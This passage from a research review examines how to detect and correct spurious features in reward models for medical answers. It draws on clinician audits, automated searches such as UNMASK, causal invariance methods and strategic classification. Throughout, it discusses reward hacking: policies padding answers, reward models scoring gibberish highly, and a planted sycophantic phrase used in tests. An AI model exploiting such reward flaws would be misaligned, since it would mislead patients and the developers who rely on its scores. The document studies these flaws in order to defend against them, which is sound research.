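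| Spangher and colleagues | Models that predict preferences | Statistical tests and a language model |
| Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) | Medical diagnosis models | Assigned evidence roles, then five medical reviewers |

Spangher and colleagues show why statistics alone can't determine a feature's role. On a forum for short stories, for example, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more votes. Comparing stories within each genre would show whether the first person still predicts votes, but no comparison can show whether it makes a story better. They ask a language model to decide whether a feature reflects a work's context or its quality. Their full procedure detected every artificial feature they planted, including a footnote mark on 55% of the well-liked jokes and 15% of the others. Deciding whether jargon is legitimate in a medical answer is much harder than detecting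 planted features like these.

Developers who assign the roles themselves can also get them wrong. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests a treatment policy by adding noise to patients' creatinine levels while holding blood pressure and related measurements fixed. It classes creatinine as non-critical, so it counts any resulting change in treatment as a fault. But creatinine is a measure of kidney function, and sepsis often damages the kidneys, so a clinician might well disagree with that classification.

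*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* is the closest study with human medical experts. Liao and colleagues hid pieces of evidence from five language models and measured how the models' preferences between diagnoses changed. They gave each piece of evidence a role relative to the diagnosis, since a rash, for example, can support lupus but has no bearing on a hernia. Their rules flagged combinations in which an absent symptom increased support for a diagnosis, or in which evidence had no path to the diagnosis through its assigned role.

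Five medical reviewers then judged 130 combinations without knowing which model had produced them or how the rules had labelled them. All five agreed on 77% of the combinations, which suggests that experts can judge concrete cases fairly consistently. After discussing the rest, they rated 111 of the 130 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. The rules had marked 20 combinations as misuse, including all 11 invalid ones. They therefore missed no clear faults in this sample, but the other nine flags were false alarms. The sample was chosen to include many suspicious combinations, so these rates don't apply to the models' behaviour in general.

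The study also found a fault that a causal graph without effect sizes would not reveal. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, is a legitimate reason to suspect the disease, but in one case removing the phrase that mentioned this history lowered a model's preference for that diagnosis by 9.5 points on a logarithmic scale. Liao and colleagues consider this excessive reliance on relevant evidence.

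Testing one feature at a time may miss faults that appear only when features are combined. Liao and colleagues recovered none of the 11 invalid combinations when they examined pieces of evidence singly, and four when they examined pairs. The comparison favours larger combinations, because the reviewers' sample came from an analysis of up to three pieces at once. Still, a reward model could respond sensibly to vocabulary and to a confident tone separately, but overrate a wrong diagnosis that has both.

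## What experts and automated searches have found in trained models

Clinicians have examined trained models other than reward models and sometimes found serious faults. Most of those models, unlike reward models, were simple enough to read as a set of rules or curves. Automated searches can test models that nobody can read, but it is hard to define what they should count as a fault.

### Asthma and pneumonia

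In the best-known case, a model for triaging pneumonia patients predicted that those with asthma were less likely to die than those without. As Digitale, Franzon and colleagues explain in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), clinicians knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they did die less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model's predictions would have given patients with asthma less of the care that was keeping them alive.

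Researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues showed the same pattern in a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for individual features and for some pairs of features. A clinician can look at the curve for asthma and see that it points the wrong way. As a causal graph:

- asthma → death (raises the risk)
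- asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

The model had learned the combined effect of the two paths. It would have stayed accurate on new patients from the same hospitals, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. Its prediction was wrong only for deciding who needs intensive care, because that decision changes the second path. A clinician had to know both how hospitals treat asthma and what asthma does to the lungs to recognize this.

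*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two corrections. An expert could set the weight of asthma to zero, which removes the error, but the model would still treat a dangerous condition as harmless. Developers could instead add a feature that records the patient's earlier care and retrain the model, which would then probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk.

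A language model can do some of this reading. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 the creatinine curve from a pneumonia model and asked for surprising patterns. GPT-4 described one and noted that wide confidence intervals made the predictions there uncertain. This is a single demonstration, so we can't infer from it how often a language model would be right.

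### Expert-augmented machine learning

The asthma fault was found because someone happened to look at the right part of the model. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a procedure in which experts review every part, the closest precedent for using structured elicitation to audit a trained model.

The study used 24,508 intensive-care cases from one hospital, each described by 17 variables such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. An algorithm called RuleFit trained many small decision trees to predict death in hospital, turned them into rules and kept the 126 most useful, each with three to five variables. For example, a rule might apply to patients over 75 with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a low score for consciousness.

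Fifteen clinicians then used a website to rate every rule. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the group of patients it defined, next to those for all patients, and rated on a five-point scale whether belonging to the group would raise or lower the risk of death. They did not see how many patients in the group had died. The task took 41 minutes on average, and each clinician received $100.

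Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules twice and took the difference:

ΔRank = rank by actual death rate − rank by the clinicians' average rating

The clinicians' ratings mostly matched the data. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by rating, the actual death rate rose steadily from one group to the next. They then investigated the twelve rules where the ratings and the data differed most, six in each direction.

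One of these rules covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians ranked its risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the data. The team that maintains the database confirmed that it gave the lowest possible score to intubated patients, who breathe through a tube and whose responsiveness staff could not assess. Of the patients who were not intubated and had genuinely low scores, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients.

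Two other rules concerned patients with a high ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air they breathed, which normally indicates healthy lungs. The clinicians expected fewer deaths among these patients than the data showed. The ratio was missing for 54% of all patients, and the researchers had filled in the average value. Because 94% of the patients with a missing ratio were not intubated, a ratio well away from the average was partly a sign of intubation. Among patients with a high ratio, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with already pointing out the problem with the missing values, so the clinicians' ratings were not the only clue.

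The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both in a model predicting deaths and in a model of the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians used it to judge how well the lungs worked, while the model predicting deaths used it to detect intubation. An audit that only compared which variables the experts and the model relied on would have found perfect agreement here and missed this difference.

Intubation was not among the 17 variables, and the clinicians did not have to name it. The researchers found it because the clinicians disagreed with the data about variables that were listed. This is an advantage over drawing a causal graph.

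However, at most half of the twelve largest disagreements pointed to a fault in the data. Gennatas and colleagues attribute six to misjudgements by clinicians, who overestimated the danger of old age on its own in two rules and underestimated the danger of high blood urea or bilirubin in four. Three other rules revealed the faults in the data. The remaining three also involved low coma scores, so the same coding error may explain them.

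Removing the disputed rules made predictions worse on patients from the original dataset but better on a recoded version of the same records and on patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement lowered accuracy again. With a moderately filtered set, the model reached its best performance with about 400 training patients instead of about 800. All the patients came from one hospital, so the study doesn't show that the benefit carries over to other hospitals.

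### Predictions and interventions

Applying this procedure to a reward model would require asking a different question from the one the clinicians answered. They estimated how many patients in a group would die, which is a question about association. The equivalent for a reward model would be whether good answers tend to use technical vocabulary. Clinicians would expect that association and it would appear in the data, so ΔRank would be near zero and the procedure would miss the spurious feature.

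Using experts' causal knowledge would work better for the warm answers that the company's filtering had made look inaccurate. A clinician would see no reason for warm answers to contain more wrong diagnoses, and the disagreement could lead developers to the filter. To catch spurious vocabulary features as well, developers would have to ask about changing only the words.

### Later versions of the procedure

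Digitale and colleagues used the method to predict when children in intensive care could safely come off a ventilator. Twenty-five clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, rated 46 rules in a median of 19.9 minutes. Their average ratings explained about two-thirds of the variation in the actual success rates.

The researchers divided each ΔRank by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so a disagreement counted more when the clinicians agreed with each other. The most extreme rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. None of them had come off it successfully in the training data, but the clinicians rated their chances as better than average. The success rate was 20% in later patients from the same unit and 40% at a second hospital, so the zero rate was partly a quirk of the training data. Digitale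 and colleagues suspect that the clinicians also misread the rule, taking 12 hours to mean that someone had judged the child ready to come off the ventilator.

Removing the three most disputed rules raised accuracy at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Digitale and colleagues consider this gain too small to matter clinically. They found no major fault in the data, so the study is not a new example of experts catching one.

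In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 389 rules for clinical plausibility, and 180 remained after selection. A panel of 15 then looked at the patients who had triggered each rule and revised its conditions. The F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught, rose from 0.52 to 0.56. The researchers also re-optimised the rules' thresholds, which may explain some of the improvement.

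The selection step is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. A low plausibility score from the experts removed a rule only if the rule's accuracy was also in the bottom third. A rule that made no clinical sense but predicted well would therefore pass, and most shortcuts fit that description. Wang and colleagues do not name any spurious feature that their experts caught.

### When people don't know what to look for

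In all these studies, clinicians judged specific statements. A reward model contains no such statements, so developers might instead show experts an explanation of its scores and ask whether anything looks wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with image classifiers.

They trained some classifiers to rely on an artificial shortcut, such as a tag in the image, and confirmed that adding the shortcut to other images usually changed the prediction. They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew about the possible shortcuts and others didn't. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut were:

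| Explanation shown | Participants not told of shortcuts | Participants told of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious. The median rating amounted to rejection only among people who knew about the shortcuts and also saw an explanation showing the importance of named concepts. This kind of explanation requires someone to name the shortcut as a concept first.

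Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations computationally, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Heat maps could highlight a visible tag in an image, but they often did so even when the classifier didn't use the tag. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, its metric can show that an explanation contains the relevant information without showing that a person would notice it. But the participants in the first study were judging dog breeds, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might well have done better. I still expect most physicians to struggle with a heat map over the words of a medical answer, since it doesn't show what the highlighted words are supposed to have in common.

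### UNMASK, step by step

*UNMASK* fully automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Its main test used a task in which the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
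2. Language models and similarity measures remove duplicates and repair faulty code, which left 172.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The pipeline then selects the ten best.
4. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. A classifier that relies on the pattern should still choose that label unusually often.
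5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. Code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the answer. The pipeline counts a pattern as used if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa used six. For example, both models were more likely to judge that a second sentence followed from the first when the two shared several words. Researchers already knew about several of these shortcuts and chose the two models for that reason, so the result is mainly evidence that the pipeline can rediscover known faults.

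The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label paired words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. It failed the last step for both models. But the test had only 27 distinct examples, and removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Film reviews gave a clearer negative result. Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted a negative label, but rewriting reviews to remove them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 film-review patterns passed this test, although a search based only on correlations would have reported all of them.

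### Derogatory words and quantified uncertainty

The pipeline is worse at determining whether a classifier should use a feature. In a dataset of online comments, it found that classifiers used all ten selected patterns to detect toxicity. Several involved mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, and a classifier that treats those as toxic is clearly flawed. But another pattern was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, although the edits often removed several patterns at once.

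Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so training the classifier to ignore them would make it worse. The pipeline's result still has some merit, because a human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their correct label. BERT may therefore rely too heavily on particular words, even though they are relevant evidence, and miss toxicity that is expressed differently.

An automated search by He and colleagues, which used edited answers to filter a language model's suggestions, identified six potential ways to exploit reward models, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty. Training three reward models to resist these features improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. In medicine, however, quantified uncertainty is often a causal feature. A patient deciding whether to have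 an operation may need to know that a complication occurs in about one case in fifty, so a clinician would probably object to removing this feature's influence.

UNMASK offers more limited evidence about reward models. It ran only the search and the statistical tests on RewardBench 2 and didn't test a reward model. It found that Markdown headings predicted the labels in the factuality questions and that an instructional opening predicted them in mathematics. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. The researchers can't tell whether that subset has no predictive surface patterns or only patterns that their code can't express.

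Some methods start from a fixed list of attributes instead of searching for them. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns how to reduce a reward model's dependence on predefined attributes, then works out which of them matter for a new dataset. This can be useful, but someone has to write the list first.

### Features that nobody can name

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. A physician's causal graph is unlikely to include whatever raises those scores, because physicians have no word for it or reason to think about it.

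An automated search can express a wider range of features, but that range is also limited. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes many differences of topic and style. The method from He and colleagues needs a language model to describe each feature in words. The hidden effect of intubation was an easier case because every clinician knows what intubation is, and the only difficulty was that nobody had recorded it.

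People can sometimes recognise a fault without knowing its cause. A clinician who sees nonsense with a high score knows that the score is wrong. Similarly, the clinicians in the intensive-care study could object to a rule without knowing about the coding error. It therefore makes sense to have experts rate some whole answers, including unusual ones with very high scores, and to investigate those where their ratings differ most from the model's scores. This would show that something is wrong with those answers, but it might not show which feature to correct or how many other answers have it.

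### Proposing, deciding and paying

Automated searches seem better at proposing features of a response's form, such as Markdown headings, because a language model can suggest hundreds of them in an afternoon. Clinicians have an advantage with features that depend on how the data were produced, as with asthma patients in intensive care. Their proposals are also less likely to share the reward model's blind spots.

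Who should judge whether a feature is spurious depends on the feature. Almost anyone can tell that a heading doesn't make a diagnosis correct. But whether jargon, reassurance or a stated probability helps a patient is a medical question, and language models have no demonstrated advantage in answering it. Adebayo and colleagues write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to judge that a signal is spurious, even though their experiments tested automated explanations.

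The clinicians in the original study received $1,500 in total, or about $12 per rule, for roughly ten hours of work, while UNMASK's language-model calls cost $9.54 for a complete run. Developers could sensibly let the automated search propose and test features, and ask experts only about those the reward model uses. Five clinicians spending ten minutes on each of ten features would work a little over eight hours in total. Developers should mix in some features that the model ignores and keep the scores hidden, since experts who know that every feature on the list is under suspicion may be too quick to judge them spurious.

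No study has directly compared experts and automated searches on the same models. Such a comparison would require models with known faults, and one recent study has a suitable design. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in clinical prediction models and had a language model investigate them by submitting queries, without telling it about the planted flaws. The language model had to explain what each model computed, list its problems in a form that a program could check, and identify relationships that contradict or go beyond standard medical knowledge. The study included 96 of these investigations, three for each model. Clinicians could answer the same questions about the same models, and researchers could then count the planted flaws each side found and the false alarms each raised.

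## Selecting features by their causal role

Suppose clinicians have sorted the features of medical answers into those that make an answer better and those that merely accompany good answers. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to build a scorer from the causal features alone. In theory, such a scorer keeps working when the other features change, for instance when a policy starts to write in a different style from the answers in the preference pairs. The direct evidence mostly goes against this idea, but it comes from models that predict outcomes such as diabetes or income from tabular datasets. A policy in training may change its answers far more than those datasets differ from one another.

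### Why causes should keep predicting

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from an invariance condition. Let Y be the quantity to predict and S a set of features. The condition is

P(Y | features in S) is the same in every environment

where an environment is any separate source of data, such as a hospital, a year or an experiment. The condition holds if S contains all the direct causes of Y and the differences between environments don't act on Y by some other route. In the medical example, answers with the same diagnosis and the same warnings would be equally good on average whether they came from a clinic's website or an online forum, even if the forum's writers used much plainer language.

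A worst-case guarantee follows, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state before testing it:

causal predictor = the predictor with the smallest value of [largest expected error over all interventions on the features]

The interventions can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee limits the error in the worst environment but doesn't ensure the lowest error in any particular one.

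*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three variables, X1 → Y → X2. Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is Y plus noise. X1 and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best predictor that uses both features gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor that uses only X1 gives X1 a weight of 1 in both environments. If somebody set X2 to a million, any predictor that used X2 would fail, while the predictor based on X1 would be as accurate as before.

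Technical vocabulary predicts quality only until somebody changes the vocabulary alone. This is the relevant similarity to X2, although technical vocabulary isn't an effect of quality as X2 is an effect of Y.

### Searching for invariance in data

Experts are one source for a list of causes. Another is to look for features whose relation to the target is the same in several datasets. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, has four steps:

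1. Collect data on the same variables from at least two environments. Nobody needs to know what differs between them, as long as it doesn't act directly on the target.
2. Take every possible set of features in turn, including the empty set, and fit a regression that predicts the target from that set.
3. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. Discard the set if they differ significantly.
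4. Output only the features that appear in every remaining set.

If the test wrongly discards a valid set at most 5% of the time, the output has at least a 95% chance of containing no false causes. This is because the true set of causes survives step 3 at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no feature outside it can appear in every surviving set.

However, the method's output can easily be empty. Suppose two datasets differ only in how X2 arises from Y. The distribution of Y is then the same in both, so the empty set passes the test and the method outputs nothing, even though X1 is a cause of Y. If the datasets differ in X1 instead, the method can find X1. The method also has to test every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets.

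Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, doesn't need a list of named features, so it can also be applied to images or text. Developers keep the environments separate instead of shuffling the data together, and train a network Φ to minimise

Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average error in environment e. The second term penalizes the network if multiplying all its predictions by some number w would reduce the error in that environment, since the slope is then nonzero. In the three-variable example, the predictor that outputs X1 has zero penalty in every environment. A larger λ gives invariance more weight relative to accuracy.

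Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test with coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. A network that only minimises its training error tends to rely on colour and then fail in the test environment. The proof that their method, invariant risk minimisation, finds the invariant features covers only linear models and requires more environments as the number of features grows.

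For a reward model, the environments might be groups of annotators or sources of prompts. Some developers have trained reward models for invariance. But if every group of annotators prefers long answers, length will predict the labels in every environment and count as invariant, even if longer answers aren't better.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models trained on causal features stay accurate in new domains. In each of 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained models on some domains and tested them on another. For example, they trained income models on other parts of the United States and tested them on New England, and they tested unemployment models on people without a high-school diploma.

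They sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, the groups looked like this:

| Group | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or plausibly affects the target even if the target may also affect it | Obesity, diet, exercise |
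| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

Of the 25 features, 4 were causal, 17 were arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 were anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal ones came last. Restricting models to causal features didn't make their accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain for models with all the features than for models with only the causal ones. Accuracy fell clearly less with the causal features in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

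Five of the tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. This is surprising, because the anti-causal features alone were no better than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

The automated methods did no better. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant risk minimisation and several related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is much more plausibly a result.

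The causal features could have failed because some features were sorted into the wrong groups. To check this, Nastl and Hardt repeated the tests after moving single features in or out of the causal groups, and also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where accuracy improved when the models were not given the skill that the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions don't support selecting causal features.

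The strict criterion discarded a lot of useful information. It counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal for deaths in hospital. For income, it kept age, gender, race and place of birth but excluded occupation and working hours. The strict group's poor results are therefore weaker evidence against selecting features by their causal role. But the arguably causal group included occupation and working hours, and it still didn't beat the full set.

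Nastl and Hardt argue that data of this kind rarely meet the theory's assumptions, though they don't dispute the theory itself. They mention two cases where causal knowledge may help. One is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. In the other, a hospital changed its records system in 2008, and models trained on the raw measurements lost much of their accuracy, while models that used groups of measurements defined by clinical experts lost little.

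### How large the shift has to be

The three-variable example can reconcile the theory with these results. If X1 and both noise terms have variance 1, the best predictor from X1 alone is X1 itself, with an average squared error of 1. The best predictor from both features is 0.5 × X1 + 0.5 × X2, with an error of 0.5. X2 reduces the error because, unlike X1, it carries information about the noise in Y.

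Now suppose that in a new domain, something adds d to every value of X2 without changing Y. The predictions that use X2 are then off by an additional d/2, so their average squared error is 0.5 + d²/4:

| Shift d | Error with X1 and X2 | Error with X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 1 |

The causal predictor does better only if d is larger than √2 (about 1.41, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations of X2). If regions or groups of patients usually differ by less than that, using all the features works better, as Nastl and Hardt found. Their simulations also showed that causal features do best only when the shift is strong.

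*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) offers a different explanation, that the invariance condition often fails. If a hidden variable affects both the features and the target, and its distribution differs between domains, even the relation between causes and target can change. Additional features can help by standing in for the hidden variable. In the medical example, case severity may affect both an answer's length and its accuracy. Severity should matter less for a reward model, which compares answers to the same prompt. The writer's expertise would still be a problem because it differs between the two answers.

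In practice, developers often have a few labelled examples from the new domain, and these can help decide which features to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, prove how many they need in the case of linear regression. Partial causal knowledge gives a list of candidate feature sets, and plentiful old data gives a predictor for each. The margin Δ is the difference in error, in the new domain, between the best candidate and a worse one. If one candidate is close to the best achievable, developers can match it once

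number of new labels ≳ log(number of candidates) / Δ

where the smallest margin counts and ≳ leaves out a constant factor. They also need a minimum number of labels that grows with the number of features. With only two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ labels, no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge.

Kostin and colleagues apply this to an example in which Y has two causes and two effects, and both causes and one of the effects shift by t. The causes alone give an error of 1, and all four features give 1/3 + t²/9. The two causes plus the effect that didn't shift give an error of 0.5, which is the best choice for large shifts, but using all four features is better up to t = 1.22. The gap between these two errors is only 0.02 at t = 1.3, compared with 0.83 at t = 3, so finding the better set takes about 40 times as many labels at the smaller shift. Causal knowledge is therefore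 easiest to exploit when the shift is large. The example also shows that an effect can be worth keeping if its relation to Y doesn't change.

### When a policy causes the shift

The shifts in these datasets came from differences between places, groups and periods, not from anyone changing high blood pressure to influence a diabetes model. A policy in training, however, responds to the reward model. If the score depends on X2 and the policy can raise X2 without improving Y, training will push X2 upwards as long as this increases the score. The resulting shift is much closer to the large interventions in the worst-case guarantee than to a move from one US region to another.

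The error formula doesn't carry over directly, though. If a policy lengthened all its answers to a prompt equally, their scores would rise by the same amount and their ranking wouldn't change. Padding does harm when it differs between answers, because the reward model can then prefer a padded answer to a better one. Some training effort also goes into padding instead of diagnoses.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with people in place of the policy, and call it strategic classification. People learn how a model makes decisions about them and change their features to get a better result. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute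 more to get hired will improve. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores but not their skill, which Miller and colleagues call gaming. The same data could come from either situation.

Reliably designing incentives for improvement provably requires solving a problem of causal inference. Suppose a procedure always finds a classifier that leads people to improve, if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. It can then be used to find the direction of a direct link between two variables, A and B, in a causal graph. B is the target, and people can change only A. If the procedure finds a classifier that improves B, then A causes B. Otherwise, B causes A. Repeating this for every link gives the direction of every arrow, which observational data generally can't provide. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve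 its effect.

This is a strong argument that developers need causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that they have to get it from experts. They could also get it from experiments, such as having patients read edited answers. The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every target and every set of costs. Without such a procedure, a company might still find a good reward for one task by luck.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that most work on strategic classification assumed that the true outcome stays the same when people change their features. Without that assumption, a learner has to account for both the change in features and the resulting change in the outcome. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it can be meaningless to call an observed feature causal or non-causal, because people often change it through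 unobserved variables. Word count, for example, rises with both warnings and padding. Giving warnings their own node in the graph solves this problem only if the reward model can distinguish them from padding.

A reward based on a non-causal feature can produce real improvement. Miller and colleagues show this with the same three variables as before and a classifier that uses only X2. The cost function for changing X1 and X2 includes an interaction term, C12, which is negative if changing both together costs less than the sum of their separate costs. The average improvement in Y is −C12. If the easiest way for a policy to write longer answers were to add useful warnings, rewarding length would improve its answers.

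### Limits on how far a policy moves

The KL penalty, with strength β, acts as a cost of this kind, so a policy can't actually push X2 as far as it likes. Its effect is easy to calculate in the three-variable example. Assume that the features of the starting policy's answers follow normal distributions and that training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty. Each independent source of variation then shifts by

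shift = weight × variance / β

The weight is the rise in score per unit of shift. The relevant source for X2 is its own noise, with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so the shift d passes the break-even point of 1.41 when β is below about 0.35. A shift of 1.41 contributes a KL divergence of d²/2 = 1. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its words, so a 300-word answer would reach 1 with an average of only about 0.003 per word. The penalty therefore keeps the shift finite but not necessarily small.

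Even so, a reward model that predicts badly after the shift may have trained a better policy. The noise in Y represents causes of quality that nobody listed. Suppose the policy can improve these as well. Doing so also raises X2, so a reward that includes X2 encourages it, while a reward based on X1 alone does not. The following table gives the gain in quality for a total KL divergence of 2. The reward that uses both features weights them equally, as in the earlier calculation, and the rows differ in how much X2 varies for reasons unrelated to quality in the starting policy's answers:

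| Standard deviation of X2's own noise | Gain in Y, reward uses X1 and X2 | Gain in Y, reward uses X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 2 |

In the second row, training shifts X2 by 2.67 on top of any rise due to better quality. This is well past the break-even point for prediction, yet the two rewards produce equally good policies. The causal reward produces a better policy only when X2 is even easier to change. The last row is probably the closest to a reward model that favours length, because padding is easy to vary and diagnoses are hard to improve. If the policy couldn't improve the unlisted causes at all, the reward based on X1 alone would produce the better policy in every row.

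An expert's list of causes is therefore not enough to decide which features a reward model should use. Developers also need to know how completely the list covers what makes an answer good, and how easily the policy could change each feature not on the list without improving the answer. Clinicians can help with the list, and developers can estimate how easily a feature changes by measuring how much it varies among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

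When it is unclear whether to include a feature, developers could train one reward model with it and one without, then have clinicians grade a sample of answers from the resulting policies. The result of Kostin and colleagues applies to linear regression, so it gives only a rough idea of how many grades this would take. It suggests that relatively few would be needed if the policy has exploited the feature heavily, because the two reward models would then differ widely in how well they predict the clinicians' grades.

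## Training reward models with lists of causal attributes

Developers can also keep an ordinary reward model, which reads the whole answer, and use a list of features only to change how they train it. Some methods train the model to ignore listed spurious features, while others train it to respond to listed causal features. A few need no list and try to separate causal from spurious features during training. In the studies so far, researchers or language models wrote the lists, so the evidence about experts is indirect.

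### Penalising a named spurious feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues start from the ideal that an answer's score would stay the same if only a spurious feature, such as length, were different. Training on this directly would take edited pairs, which they consider very hard to make for length. They settle for a weaker condition, that the reward model's internal representation of an answer should be statistically independent of the feature. To enforce it, they sort the training answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

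loss = average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins)

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight.

This condition is too strict for the medical example, where 82% of the technical answers are correct but only 58% of the plain ones are. A perfect reward model that gave 1 point for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one would average 0.82 on technical answers and 0.58 on plain ones. The penalty would push the model to close that gap, even though its scores don't depend on vocabulary. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which compares the bins separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones. If the chosen answer is always the correct one, the perfect model gives every chosen answer 1 point and every rejected answer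 0, so the penalty disappears. The conditional version could still do harm when applied to length, because longer chosen answers tend to contain more warnings and deserve higher scores.

To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%. The user's tentative guess was correct in all of these prompts, so the phrase was always true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can weaken the influence of a planted phrase, but it didn't test whether the penalty stops a policy from endorsing a user's mistakes.

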